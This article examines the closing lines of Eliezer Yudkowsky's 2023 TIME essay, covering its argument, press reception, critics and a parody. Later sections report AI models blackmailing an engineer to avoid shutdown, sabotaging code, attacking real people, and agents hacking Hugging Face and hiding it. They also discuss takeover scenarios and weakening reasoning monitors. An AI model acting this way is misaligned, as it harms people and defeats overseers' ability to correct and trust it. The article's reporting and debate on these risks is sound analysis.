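# "Everyone will die, including children" and "Shut it down": the closing lines of Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME essay

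## The 2023 TIME essay and its last lines

On 29 March 2023, TIME published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, under the headline "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down." Yudkowsky predicted that AI smarter than people would kill everyone, and he called on governments to halt the training of stronger systems everywhere and indefinitely. He ended with a short paragraph warning that everyone will die if the work goes ahead, including children, followed by the three-word paragraph "Shut it down." Readers have since quoted, parodied and disputed these closing lines, from "We are not ready" to "Shut it down".

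Yudkowsky did not attend high school or college. He helped found the field of AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity want. In 2000 he and Brian and Sabine Atkins set up the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. By MIRI's account, it first aimed to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had realised that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. It now combines research with public outreach, and it wants AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment.

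### From research to public warnings

For most of its history MIRI addressed specialists through workshops, research on the mathematics underlying alignment and long technical discussions. Around 2020 its leaders lost confidence that this research, or anyone else's, would succeed in time. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that the institute's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. A later profile in TIME (2023) treats the announcement as serious despite its date, citing as evidence that MIRI does not match its employees' retirement savings because it expects AI to make ordinary retirement planning pointless. This policy is better evidence of general pessimism than of the exact figure of zero, and by the time of the profile Yudkowsky put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 99%. People in the field use "p(doom)" for a person's estimate of the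 probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

Yudkowsky had given up on making such systems safe and decided to spend his time telling people not to build them. He began on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, whose episode *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) came out on 20 February, a little over five weeks before the essay. The hosts had prepared an agenda that started from ChatGPT, but they abandoned it partway through because, one of them said, nothing else mattered. Yudkowsky feared later systems, and told them that ChatGPT itself was no danger because it was not smart enough to do anything really wrong. The hosts then recorded an introduction advising listeners who were not ready for an existential crisis to skip the episode.

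Their openness surprised Yudkowsky. "I expected to be a tiny voice shouting into the void," he told TIME. When people listened, he decided to do more of the same, and he went on other podcasts, including one hosted by Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas, and gave a TED talk. In 2023 MIRI also shifted much of its effort to a general audience, after the success of ChatGPT had widened the discussion of extinction risk. Yudkowsky wrote the TIME essay in the first weeks of this shift, for people who had never heard the argument.

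### The pause letter

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about two weeks before the essay. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general.

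The letter's page is dated 22 March, but it reached the news a week later, and Yudkowsky describes the letter as published on the same day as his essay. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were the best known. The heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, had also signed. The count on the letter's page later reached 31,810.

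Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. Its first paragraphs deal with AI of "human-competitive" intelligence. Yudkowsky thought the key issue was what happens after AI becomes smarter than people, and that a laboratory might cross the critical line without noticing. His complaint was partly about emphasis, since the signatories did ask whether humanity should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and they mentioned loss of control over civilisation. But they put these worries beside propaganda and lost jobs, and did not write that the likely result was everyone's death.

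### The essay from beginning to end

After explaining his refusal, Yudkowsky predicts that if anyone builds a superhuman AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances", the most likely result is that everyone on Earth will die. A superhuman AI is one much more capable than people at nearly every mental task. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about humans or about sentient life in general, and that an AI without that care would treat people as material for other purposes. He compares humanity fighting such an AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. He also argues that the AI would not stay confined to computers for long, because laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences sent by email.

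He then argues that no laboratory has a plan for surviving this. OpenAI intended to have some future AI do the alignment work, and he thought that hearing this should make any sensible person panic. He says DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had "no plan at all", but gives no argument for this. In an aside, he raises the moral worry that people might create conscious minds without knowing it, because nobody can read what goes on inside these systems. He says the danger of extinction does not depend on that.

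Yudkowsky argues that a six-month pause is too short. Researchers took more than sixty years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and he thinks making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill everyone, could easily take half as long. That would be thirty years, or sixty times the length of the proposed pause. The thirty-year estimate is a guess by analogy, with no calculation behind it, but his argument would hold even if the number were much smaller. He also thinks researchers would have to succeed at the first critical attempt, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

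Yudkowsky writes that many of the people building these systems expect a catastrophe but don't stop, because each believes that others would carry on if he or she resigned. He therefore turns to people outside the industry. Friends had told him that outsiders, on first hearing of the risk, tended to say that maybe nobody should build such a thing. In a podcast interview recorded the day after publication, he said these reports were why he wrote the essay. Until then, he had assumed that a halt had no popular support. He still thought governments were very unlikely to adopt one, but he thought it foolish and undignified not even to say what ought to be done.

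Yudkowsky then quotes a private email his partner sent him on 16 March, which he prints with her permission. She wrote that her daughter Nina had lost a tooth on the same day the two adults were taking in GPT-4's results on standardised tests, and that it was all going too fast. Yudkowsky comments that when people inside the field grieve that a daughter may not grow up, the time for political manoeuvring over a six-month moratorium has passed.

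Only now does he set out his own demand. He wants an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. A large training run is the computation, on thousands of specialised chips, that produces a leading AI model. If he could write the laws freely, he might exempt AI trained only for problems in biology and never on text from the internet, but he would drop even this if it complicated matters. (In the interview he connected the exemption with a hope of making people themselves more intelligent, which he considered a safer route than building very intelligent machines.)

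For enforcement, Yudkowsky calls on governments to shut down all the large GPU clusters, the sets of linked AI chips on which companies train their models, and to track every such chip sold. He also wants them to cap the computing power that anyone may use for training, and to lower the cap over the years because improved training methods yield a more capable system each year from the same amount of computation. International agreements would keep the work from moving abroad, and states should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike, the proposal that drew the fiercest dispute. Yudkowsky then returns to Nina, who might live if such a policy passed, and tells policymakers that under business as usual their own children will die too.

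### The closing lines

At this point, "Shut it all down." stands alone as a paragraph. The closing lines come directly after it, with four sentences totaling forty-two words, split into one short paragraph and one very short one.

The essay's second-to-last paragraph begins "We are not ready." Yudkowsky then writes that humanity is not on course to be "significantly readier in the foreseeable future". He predicts, "If we go ahead on this everyone will die, including children", and adds that these children "did not choose this" and "did not do anything wrong". The final paragraph is "Shut it down."

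The warning about children stands between two commands, "Shut it all down" and "Shut it down", which differ only in the word "all". The headline also contains the longer form. Magazine editors often write headlines, so an editor may have taken the phrase from the essay, rather than Yudkowsky echoing his own title. Yudkowsky uses similar wording earlier in the text. He says of the biology exemption that he would sooner "just shut it all down", and two consecutive sentences in the enforcement passage begin with "Shut down all".

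Most of the final paragraph also follows an earlier passage in the essay. Halfway through, before the email, Yudkowsky writes "We are not prepared", says humanity is not on course to be prepared "in any reasonable time window", and concludes, "If we actually do this, we are all going to die." The closing lines make the same claims in the same order: humanity is not ready, is not on course to become ready, and will die if the work continues. He adds the clause about children and the order to stop, and changes the subject of the prediction from "we" to "everyone".

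The essay predicts extinction several times, so it is easy to attribute the wrong sentence to its ending. "Literally everyone on Earth will die" comes from the opening description of the danger. A few paragraphs later, Yudkowsky extends the forecast to "all biological life on Earth". "If we actually do this, we are all going to die" appears in the middle of the essay. Only the closing prediction, "everyone will die, including children", mentions children, though Yudkowsky has already written about a girl named Nina and the policymakers' own children.

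The essay's closing lines differ sharply in tone from the end of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which promises a flourishing future with AI and then makes an appeal: "Let's enjoy a long AI summer, not rush unprepared into a fall." Both endings warn against going ahead unprepared, but the letter offers a reward for waiting, while Yudkowsky offers nothing beyond survival.

### Versions of the text

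The essay has two titles, so citations with different titles can refer to the same essay. The headline on the TIME page is about shutting it all down, but the page's metadata, the hidden description that search engines and link previews use, has the title "The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough". The page's web address also contains the words "open letter not enough". The metadata title fits the essay's opening, which comments on the pause letter, but leaves out what Yudkowsky proposed instead.

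Yudkowsky agreed to have a longer version cross-posted on a discussion forum because TIME's page was behind a paywall in some countries and crowded with advertisements. The cross-post reproduces the essay and adds two addenda, dated 30 and 31 March and totaling well over a thousand words, in which he answers critics of the enforcement passage. In this version, "Shut it down." no longer ends the page but is followed directly by a discussion of law and force.

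The wording differs slightly between copies. In the cross-post, the enforcement passage includes the sentence "No exceptions for governments and militaries." About ninety minutes after TIME published the essay, jacquesthibs (2023), a user of the same circle of forums, posted long excerpts in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, where the sentence reads "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries." Since jacquesthibs was copying from TIME so early, the longer wording probably appeared on the magazine's page that evening. The shorter one could come from a later edit or from Yudkowsky's manuscript. The difference doesn't change the meaning, because he rules out all exceptions in the previous paragraph. The closing lines are identical in both copies.

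## What the last lines claim and why they mention children

A reader who sees only the closing lines has to guess what "this" and "it" refer to, how sure Yudkowsky is, and why he expects everyone to die. He answers most of these questions earlier in the essay, and he and his colleagues at MIRI have since answered the rest.

### "If we go ahead on this"

"This" refers to building superhuman AI with roughly the knowledge and methods of 2023, not to using chatbots. No nearby noun makes that clear, but much earlier in the TIME essay Yudkowsky predicts what will happen if somebody builds "a too-powerful AI, under present conditions". He thought humanity could in principle survive building something much smarter than itself, but that this would require precision, preparation and new scientific insights, and probably an AI whose workings people could read.

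"Go ahead" covers all large training runs, including any that would turn out harmless. Yudkowsky wanted to stop them all because he thought nobody could calculate in advance when a system would become dangerous. He predicted that everyone would die shortly after someone built superhuman AI, but he named no year or model, so humanity's survival of the far stronger systems trained since March 2023 doesn't refute him. The prediction is therefore hard to test, as critics later complained.

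### "Everyone will die"

Near the start of the essay, Yudkowsky calls extinction the "most likely result", and a few paragraphs later he introduces the prediction with "I expect". He drops both phrases by the middle, and the closing lines predict the deaths without either hedge. The hedges were weak anyway, since he explains that he means "the obvious thing that would happen" and not a remote chance. In an addendum two days after publication, he summed up the essay by saying that if anyone builds a sufficiently powerful AI "under anything remotely like present conditions, everyone will die". He put the condition back but kept "will", so the flat wording was probably deliberate.

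"Will" is a small exaggeration for someone who puts the chance of everyone dying at 99%, as Yudkowsky did later that year. But a much lower probability could justify a halt. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a longer statement of the institute's position, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who thought 10% within twenty years was a reasonable figure to give governments. He later said the risk was above 50%. A reader who accepted Hinton's lower number might well support a moratorium but would have to call the closing prediction false.

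Yudkowsky's prediction depends on three claims: that a superhuman AI would have goals nobody intended, that it could defeat humanity, and that people would get no second try. It needs all three because people could switch off a weak AI with bad goals, would have little to fear from a powerful one with good goals, and could correct the first failure if they survived it.

The claim about goals rests on how companies train these systems. They adjust billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, which selects for good behaviour in training but doesn't show what the model will pursue elsewhere. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, compare this process to evolution. Someone watching natural selection would have struggled to predict that it would produce people who enjoy ice cream. Yudkowsky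 and Soares think an AI's eventual preferences are just as hard to predict, and very unlikely to match human ones. In their view, such an AI would kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else, without needing to hate them.

As for the power to defeat humanity, MIRI argues that AI won't stay near human level for long. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, engineers can add computing power more easily than evolution could enlarge the brain, and an AI could help improve its own design. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing to surpassing every human player in three days, without seeing a human game. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares compares his confidence to that of someone playing chess against grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. He is sure of the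 result but less sure which piece will deliver checkmate.

Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects that intelligence doesn't remove the physical obstacles to killing everyone. An AI would have to move huge amounts of material and prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing. This is a better objection to a quick and total extinction than to the danger in general. An AI that couldn't kill everyone within a few years might still kill a great many people, or kill everyone more slowly.

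The lack of a second try separates AI from other dangerous technologies, whose engineers learned from accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into before and after the point at which an AI could kill everyone. Engineers can test their ideas only before that point, on systems too weak to kill everyone, but the ideas have to work after it.

### The 2025 book and its critics

The book's title repeats the closing prediction but replaces "we go ahead on this" with "anyone builds it", which makes it clear that a single builder would be enough. The book also spells out a condition that the essay left to the word "this": the artificial superintelligence is built "using anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas.

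Because of this "if," the authors can be nearly certain about the consequence while remaining unsure whether people will decide to build such an AI. In October 2026 Soares said there was a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than a decade left, but Gioino reports that he also told his interviewer, "I don't think it's inevitable."

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers theory and parable where readers would expect evidence. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they begin by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. The chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals includes about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented company, but almost no research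 on real models.

Barnett and colleagues want a theory that makes predictions about weaker systems, so that observations could count against it. They don't demand to see a murderous superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a friendly chatbot as weak evidence, because its makers trained it to sound friendly whatever its motives. The critics reply that the same reasoning could lead someone to suspect that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists real misbehaviour, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic outbursts, but the critics call all of it recognisably human and therefore poor evidence for alien goals.

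They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can shape a brain only through the genome, which holds much less information than the brain, whereas training adjusts every number in the model directly. They think this makes the result of training much more predictable, just as a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. They also expect a gradual transition, with a long period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world, much as Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't wipe out humanity. During that period, people could find problems and fix them.

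Some people who don't build AI share the complaint about the book's reasoning. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writings but less coherent, with premises they don't fully explain.

Readers replied to Barnett and colleagues beneath a copy of the essay on a discussion forum. One argued that many claims about AI risk have to rest on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. Another thought it didn't matter whether an AI's goals would be alien, since a superintelligent human with selfish goals would probably cause a disaster too. Both are good arguments, but the first also weakens the closing lines. If today's systems provide little evidence about superhuman AI, the case for extinction has to rest on a series of untested inferences. Those can justify serious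 alarm more easily than near-certainty, so "most likely" is easier to defend than "will".

An incident in July 2026 gave some evidence on whether people can learn from smaller failures. About 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and in many cases tried to hide what they had done, apparently without lasting harm. Soares told the same interviewer that this gave him hope, because the public could now see parts of his argument for themselves. It was also the kind of intermediate warning his critics had expected. But people can only correct a failure they know about. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in a review for the book's first anniversary (So8res is Soares's forum name), write that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May. By their account, the company gave only a partial explanation at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that things were much worse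 than it had implied.

### "Including children"

"Everyone" already includes children. Mentioning them separately adds that some of the dead did not consent ("did not choose this") and were not guilty ("did not do anything wrong").

Yudkowsky leads up to the clause by writing first about Nina, a girl he knows, and then about policymakers' children. In the part of his partner's email that he prints, about Nina's lost tooth, she mentions grief but not death. Yudkowsky brings up death in his comment on the email. He later imagines himself and his partner holding each other because governments have acted and "maybe Nina will live". Immediately afterwards he warns policymakers about "their own kids", and a few lines later he writes of children in general.

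Futurism, a technology news site, described the passage about Nina and the warning about "their own kids" as "but what about the children" posturing, without quoting the closing lines. The reporter called Yudkowsky's partner the mother of his child and Nina the couple's daughter, but he says neither in the essay. The reporter also misapplied the warning to anyone uneasy about AI, when Yudkowsky wrote it about policymakers. The reporter nevertheless ended by suggesting that Yudkowsky's view might be worth hearing.

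The charge is unfair because Yudkowsky didn't use children in place of a reason to believe him. His claims about goals, power and the lack of a second try would have the same support if the essay never mentioned children. The email shows that someone close to the field was sincerely afraid, but it isn't evidence that she was right. A reader who rejects the prediction has no reason to accept it because the essay mentions children.

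If a reader accepts that everyone will die, the words "including children" have a moral implication. Someone might be willing to risk death for what advanced AI could bring, such as cures for diseases, but can't accept that risk on behalf of a six-year-old. Engineers can resign and policymakers can change the law, while children can do neither and share none of the blame. Most adults never agreed to the risk either, and a farmer far from any AI laboratory is as innocent as a child. Yudkowsky could have made the same point about nearly everyone alive, but it is hardest to dispute when made about children.

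He was also trying to put pressure on people. He explains that he thought a demand as large as his could succeed only if policymakers realised that their own children would die if nothing changed. This is an open appeal to people's fear for their families, and whether it is fair depends on whether the prediction is true.

### "We are not ready"

Yudkowsky begins the closing lines with two claims about alignment: that humanity isn't ready, and that it isn't on track to become "significantly readier in the foreseeable future". More than three years later, researchers have results that bear on both.

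The most encouraging results come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a failure in which models in fictional dilemmas took plainly unethical actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations, and its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set to about 1%. They then trained the model on conversations much less like the test, in which it advises a person facing an ethical dilemma. This worked equally well with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader automated assessment.

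Yudkowsky complained in 2023 that nobody knew how to make an AI care. Kutasov and colleagues have since found that teaching a model reasons works better than drilling good behaviour, but also that a model can pass a test without becoming much safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it, yet still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Yudkowsky and Soares would place all these experiments before the gap, because people could inspect and retrain the systems at will.

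Yudkowsky had also mocked OpenAI's plan to have a future AI do "our AI alignment homework". Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a modest version of that idea. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery, and the best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. The plan now looks less absurd than it did in 2023. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, which they distinguish from problems where a human judge might not notice the AI's mistakes. Aligning a superhuman AI will probably involve many problems of that harder kind.

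Other work from the same year is less reassuring. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while acting as agents. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from an Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside models, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude and other systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. He adds that alignment training often changes a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts.

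Lindsey also reports a problem that grows as models become more capable. Developers catch much bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team once aimed mainly to understand these systems fully, but it has shifted towards research that could help with safety at once or within about 18 months, including ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly. Yudkowsky's remark about "giant inscrutable arrays" is out of date if it means that nobody can read anything inside a model, but full understanding is still a long way off.

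"We are not ready" therefore holds up well, and some people inside the companies agree with it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. The claim that we are not on track to be significantly readier holds up less well, because researchers now have methods that they lacked in 2023. But better methods make people readier only if they improve faster than the danger grows. Yudkowsky could answer that he was comparing alignment with capabilities, which he said were "vastly, vastly ahead" and which have grown enormously since then.

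### "Shut it down"

The essay's measures are narrower than "Shut it down" could suggest, since "it" is as vague as "this" and could mean all AI. They cover only large GPU clusters, large training runs and any training above the falling ceiling on computing power, which leaves small systems alone at least until the ceiling reaches them. Yudkowsky didn't define "large", so a legislator would have to choose the number. His possible exception for biology was narrow, since an AI's makers would have to stop before it began "talking or planning".

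Soares still wants much the same thing. Gioino reports that when Soares was asked in 2026 what he would do with an unlimited budget, he said he would buy the chip supply chain and stop supplying chips.

Some people in the AI industry have called for measures well short of a shutdown. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

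Amodei rejects a general pause. Under his plan, companies could train ever larger models unless the government stepped in. Yudkowsky would ban all training runs above the ceiling, by anyone. Even the longer of Amodei's two waiting periods is about half the six months that Yudkowsky had dismissed as too short.

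## How the essay was received, quoted and parodied

Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House about the essay's AI prediction on 30 March 2023, the day after the essay came out.

According to the official transcript, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Doocy began with the pause letter and asked whether the government would regulate AI as the signatories wanted. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had released the previous October. Doocy then quoted an expert from MIRI, whom he didn't name, as saying that without an indefinite pause on AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die." He asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" and the room laughed.

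Jean-Pierre laughed too, and told Doocy his delivery was "quite something". "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She replied that there was "a comprehensive process in place", and that the White House had seen the letter and understood the concerns behind it. Doocy then asked whether Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware. She said the administration was taking the matter very seriously, but she didn't want to get ahead of its findings. During the exchange she said "comprehensive process" five times and thanked Doocy "for the drama".

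She never said whether she thought the prediction was true. She had seen the pause letter, whose signatories hadn't predicted everyone's death. Doocy mentioned neither Yudkowsky nor TIME, so she may not have known about the essay. The laughter followed a deadpan understatement, which makes it weak evidence that anyone in the room was dismissing the danger.

Some reports wrongly date the briefing to Friday, including Asher (2023) in the Independent, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, and Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling About Slaughter*. The transcript is dated Thursday, and in it Jean-Pierre says the pause letter was released "yesterday" and the Transgender Day of Visibility, 31 March, is "tomorrow". By 08:57 on Friday, hours before an afternoon briefing could have started, Greg_Colbourn was already discussing the clip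 beneath the excerpts that jacquesthibs had posted. He compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians and television hosts make light of a comet heading for Earth.

Doocy quoted the TIME essay's opening description of the danger rather than its ending. He left out Yudkowsky's hedge, "most likely", which made his version as unqualified as the closing prediction, and he made the outcome depend on whether there was an indefinite pause. Asher then put Doocy's paraphrase about the pause inside the quotation marks, as if Yudkowsky had written it. Asher also wrote that Jean-Pierre had seen a letter "from the institute", which confuses MIRI with the Future of Life Institute.

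### What the headlines used

Most headline writers did not quote the closing lines. The headline on Asher's report used Doocy's quotation, "literally everyone on Earth will die". Mediaite's editors wrote their own version, about the "Slaughter of All Life On Earth In Robot Apocalypse". Nobody at the briefing had mentioned robots, and there are none in the essay.

Other outlets emphasized the demand to shut AI down over the prediction that everyone will die. Bhaimiya's Business Insider article, *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology*, had "shut it all down" and "indefinite and worldwide" in its headline. Bhaimiya called Yudkowsky's warnings bombastic but quoted his prediction accurately, including the words "most likely". Futurism took "just shut it all down" from his remarks on the biology exemption and added "by any means necessary", a phrase he hadn't written and that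 removes the limits he set on enforcement. Some press reports went further and wrongly said that he wanted nuclear strikes.

One headline, The Epoch Times' *'If We Go Ahead on This Everyone Will Die' Warns AI Expert* (2023), quotes the ending but stops just before the clause about children. A copy of the article on the website of Glenn Beck, a conservative American broadcaster, ends with all four closing sentences, with a comma added after "this". The article says Yudkowsky proposed confining AI to problems in biology, but he had only considered exempting AI used solely for such problems from the shutdown.

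The line from the opening, "Literally everyone on Earth will die", probably spread more widely than the closing prediction because it makes sense by itself. Readers need the rest of the essay to know what "this" means in the closing prediction.

### Would it alienate people?

Members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, argued about whether the essay would win anyone over. Many of them already worried about AI. "In the end, I expect this will just alienate people," jacquesthibs wrote a few hours after posting excerpts from the essay, adding that the proposal wouldn't work and that making it would damage the field's credibility with people who cared about alignment but also wanted to use AI to improve the world.

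Another member, lilly, disagreed, saying that friends and relatives outside the movement had become noticeably more worried about AI over the previous months. lilly thought that anyone who had tried ChatGPT could see the danger in a powerful, poorly understood technology that was advancing quickly with little regulation. When jacquesthibs answered with links to 19 critical tweets, lilly replied that a search for all tweets linking to the essay showed that hostile ones were a minority.

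To get beyond guesswork, lilly sent the essay to four friends who didn't work on AI, didn't belong to the movement and didn't live in the San Francisco Bay Area:

- The first found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but took seriously that experts believed it and favoured slowing development drastically.
- The second agreed that powerful, rapidly developing and poorly understood AI was dangerous and wanted safeguards, but found the essay overwrought and its argument incomplete. Why would an AI want our atoms? This friend compared the argument to Descartes' attempt to prove God's existence from the definition of a perfect being.
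- The third found the essay hard to argue with, felt as unqualified to dispute it as an anti-vaxxer arguing with virologists, and thought slowing down was obviously right.
- The fourth found the tone a little over the top and still expected AI to make the world better, but wanted more safeguards.

None of the four friends seems to have been alienated, which is some evidence against jacquesthibs's fear. But lilly had chosen them for being smart and reasonable, and said they were "definitely not representative TIME readers". People are also usually kinder to an article when a friend has sent it to them. Nobody gave a calmer essay to a similar group, so the test can't show whether the harsh ending helped or hurt. In lilly's summary, none of the friends calls for the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky wanted. The first and third relied heavily on expert opinion, and many experts put the risk far lower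 than he did.

TeddyW, who works on AI, took offence at Yudkowsky's claim that many researchers carry on despite expecting a catastrophe. TeddyW wrote that they carry on because they don't believe the prediction and expect AI to do great good: "We are not the monsters that Yudkowsky makes us out to be." RobBensinger, who worked at MIRI, answered that he knew many people in the field who thought AI was likely to kill everyone and worked on it anyway. Linch, another member, hadn't met anyone building advanced AI who put the chance above 50%, but often talked to people at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind who put it between 0.1% and 10%. Linch saw little moral difference between a 5% risk of killing people and a 50% one. These are personal impressions, but Linch's suggests that Yudkowsky was right that some builders accept a serious risk, and wrong if he meant that most of them expect a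 catastrophe.

Other members thought a shocking essay could be useful. JWS had doubts about how Yudkowsky wrote it but wondered whether "breaking the Overton Window", the range of ideas people consider respectable to discuss, was worth the hostile reaction. NickLaing argued that extreme demands can increase support for a movement's moderates, though he admitted there was little evidence either way. RobertM objected to judging the essay by its publicity value at all and thought people should say what they believe.

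Greg_Colbourn wrote that he had broken down in tears after reading the essay, and ended his comment with "Shut it all down." This is an early case of a reader using Yudkowsky's words as a slogan. The phrase comes just before the essay's closing lines, which use the shorter "Shut it down."

By 31 March jacquesthibs was more hopeful. The essay had spread much further than expected, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had begun following Yudkowsky on Twitter. This made jacquesthibs think that rich and powerful people might put more money into alignment. Bezos's follow and a question at a White House briefing both show that the essay reached people MIRI's technical papers had never reached, though following someone shows curiosity at most and a briefing question doesn't change policy.

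Brian_Tomasik thought public alarm was the most plausible way to slow AI down, but he also warned that if nothing very bad happened for a few years, people might conclude that the doomsayers had overreacted and ignore the next warning. More than three years later, that loss of credibility hasn't happened on any large scale. AI company employees signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They may well have been responding to the systems they were building, so the letter is better evidence that the essay did no lasting harm than that it helped.

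### The April Fools' parody

Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote a criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, parodied the essay on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky had founded. *Shutting down AI is not enough. We need to destroy all technology* (Barnett, 2023), posted on 1 April, copied Yudkowsky's response to the pause letter. Barnett praised Yudkowsky's proposed moratorium as better than none, but refused to endorse it because it understated the danger and asked for too little.

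Barnett himself proposes destroying all human technology, including sharpened stones. After burning everything, people would have to forget how to make fire. Any exception would make it more likely that someone rebuilds civilisation within a few thousand years and resumes training large models. He might let people keep their knowledge of germs, but not if it complicated matters. He would cap the calories anyone may gather, and lower the cap over the generations in case natural selection makes people cleverer. If a tribe caught too many gazelles, others should be willing to strangle its members one by one.

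| | TIME essay | Barnett's parody |
|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | "including for governments or militaries" | "including for sharpened stones and hand axes" |
| What to shut down | "all the large GPU clusters" | "all the roads" |
| What to track | "all GPUs sold" | "all gazelles" |
| How long people will be unready | "in the foreseeable future" | "any time in the next million years" |
| What will happen | "everyone will die, including children" | "everyone will suffer, including children" |
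| Last words | "Shut it down." | "Shut it down." |

Barnett ends by repeating 39 of the 42 words in Yudkowsky's closing lines, replacing only "foreseeable future" and "die". He doesn't explain why he changed "die" to "suffer", but the change makes the warning apply to his own plan, since destroying all technology would certainly make everyone suffer. The words about children who did nothing wrong, which he left unchanged, fit any policy that affects everybody, so they can't help a reader decide which policy is right.

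The joke relies on a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes a principle by showing that it leads to an absurd conclusion. If any risk of extinction justifies banning whatever adds to it, nothing is exempt, not even fire and farming, which were also steps towards AI. This argument works against someone who would accept any sacrifice to remove any risk, however small.

It fails against someone who thinks extinction is likely but also weighs the harm that preventing it would do. Suppose, for illustration, that a moratorium would cut the chance of extinction from 99% to 30%. It would delay some useful inventions but remove most of the danger. Destroying all technology could lower the risk by at most another 30 percentage points, and would kill most of the world's eight billion people through hunger and disease. A person who accepted these numbers could support the moratorium and reject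 Barnett's plan without contradiction. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, the moratorium could lower it by at most one point, so its drawbacks matter much more.

Barnett's parody shows one real gap in the essay. Yudkowsky didn't say how low his falling ceiling on computing power should go, and Barnett's shrinking calorie limit likewise has no stated minimum.

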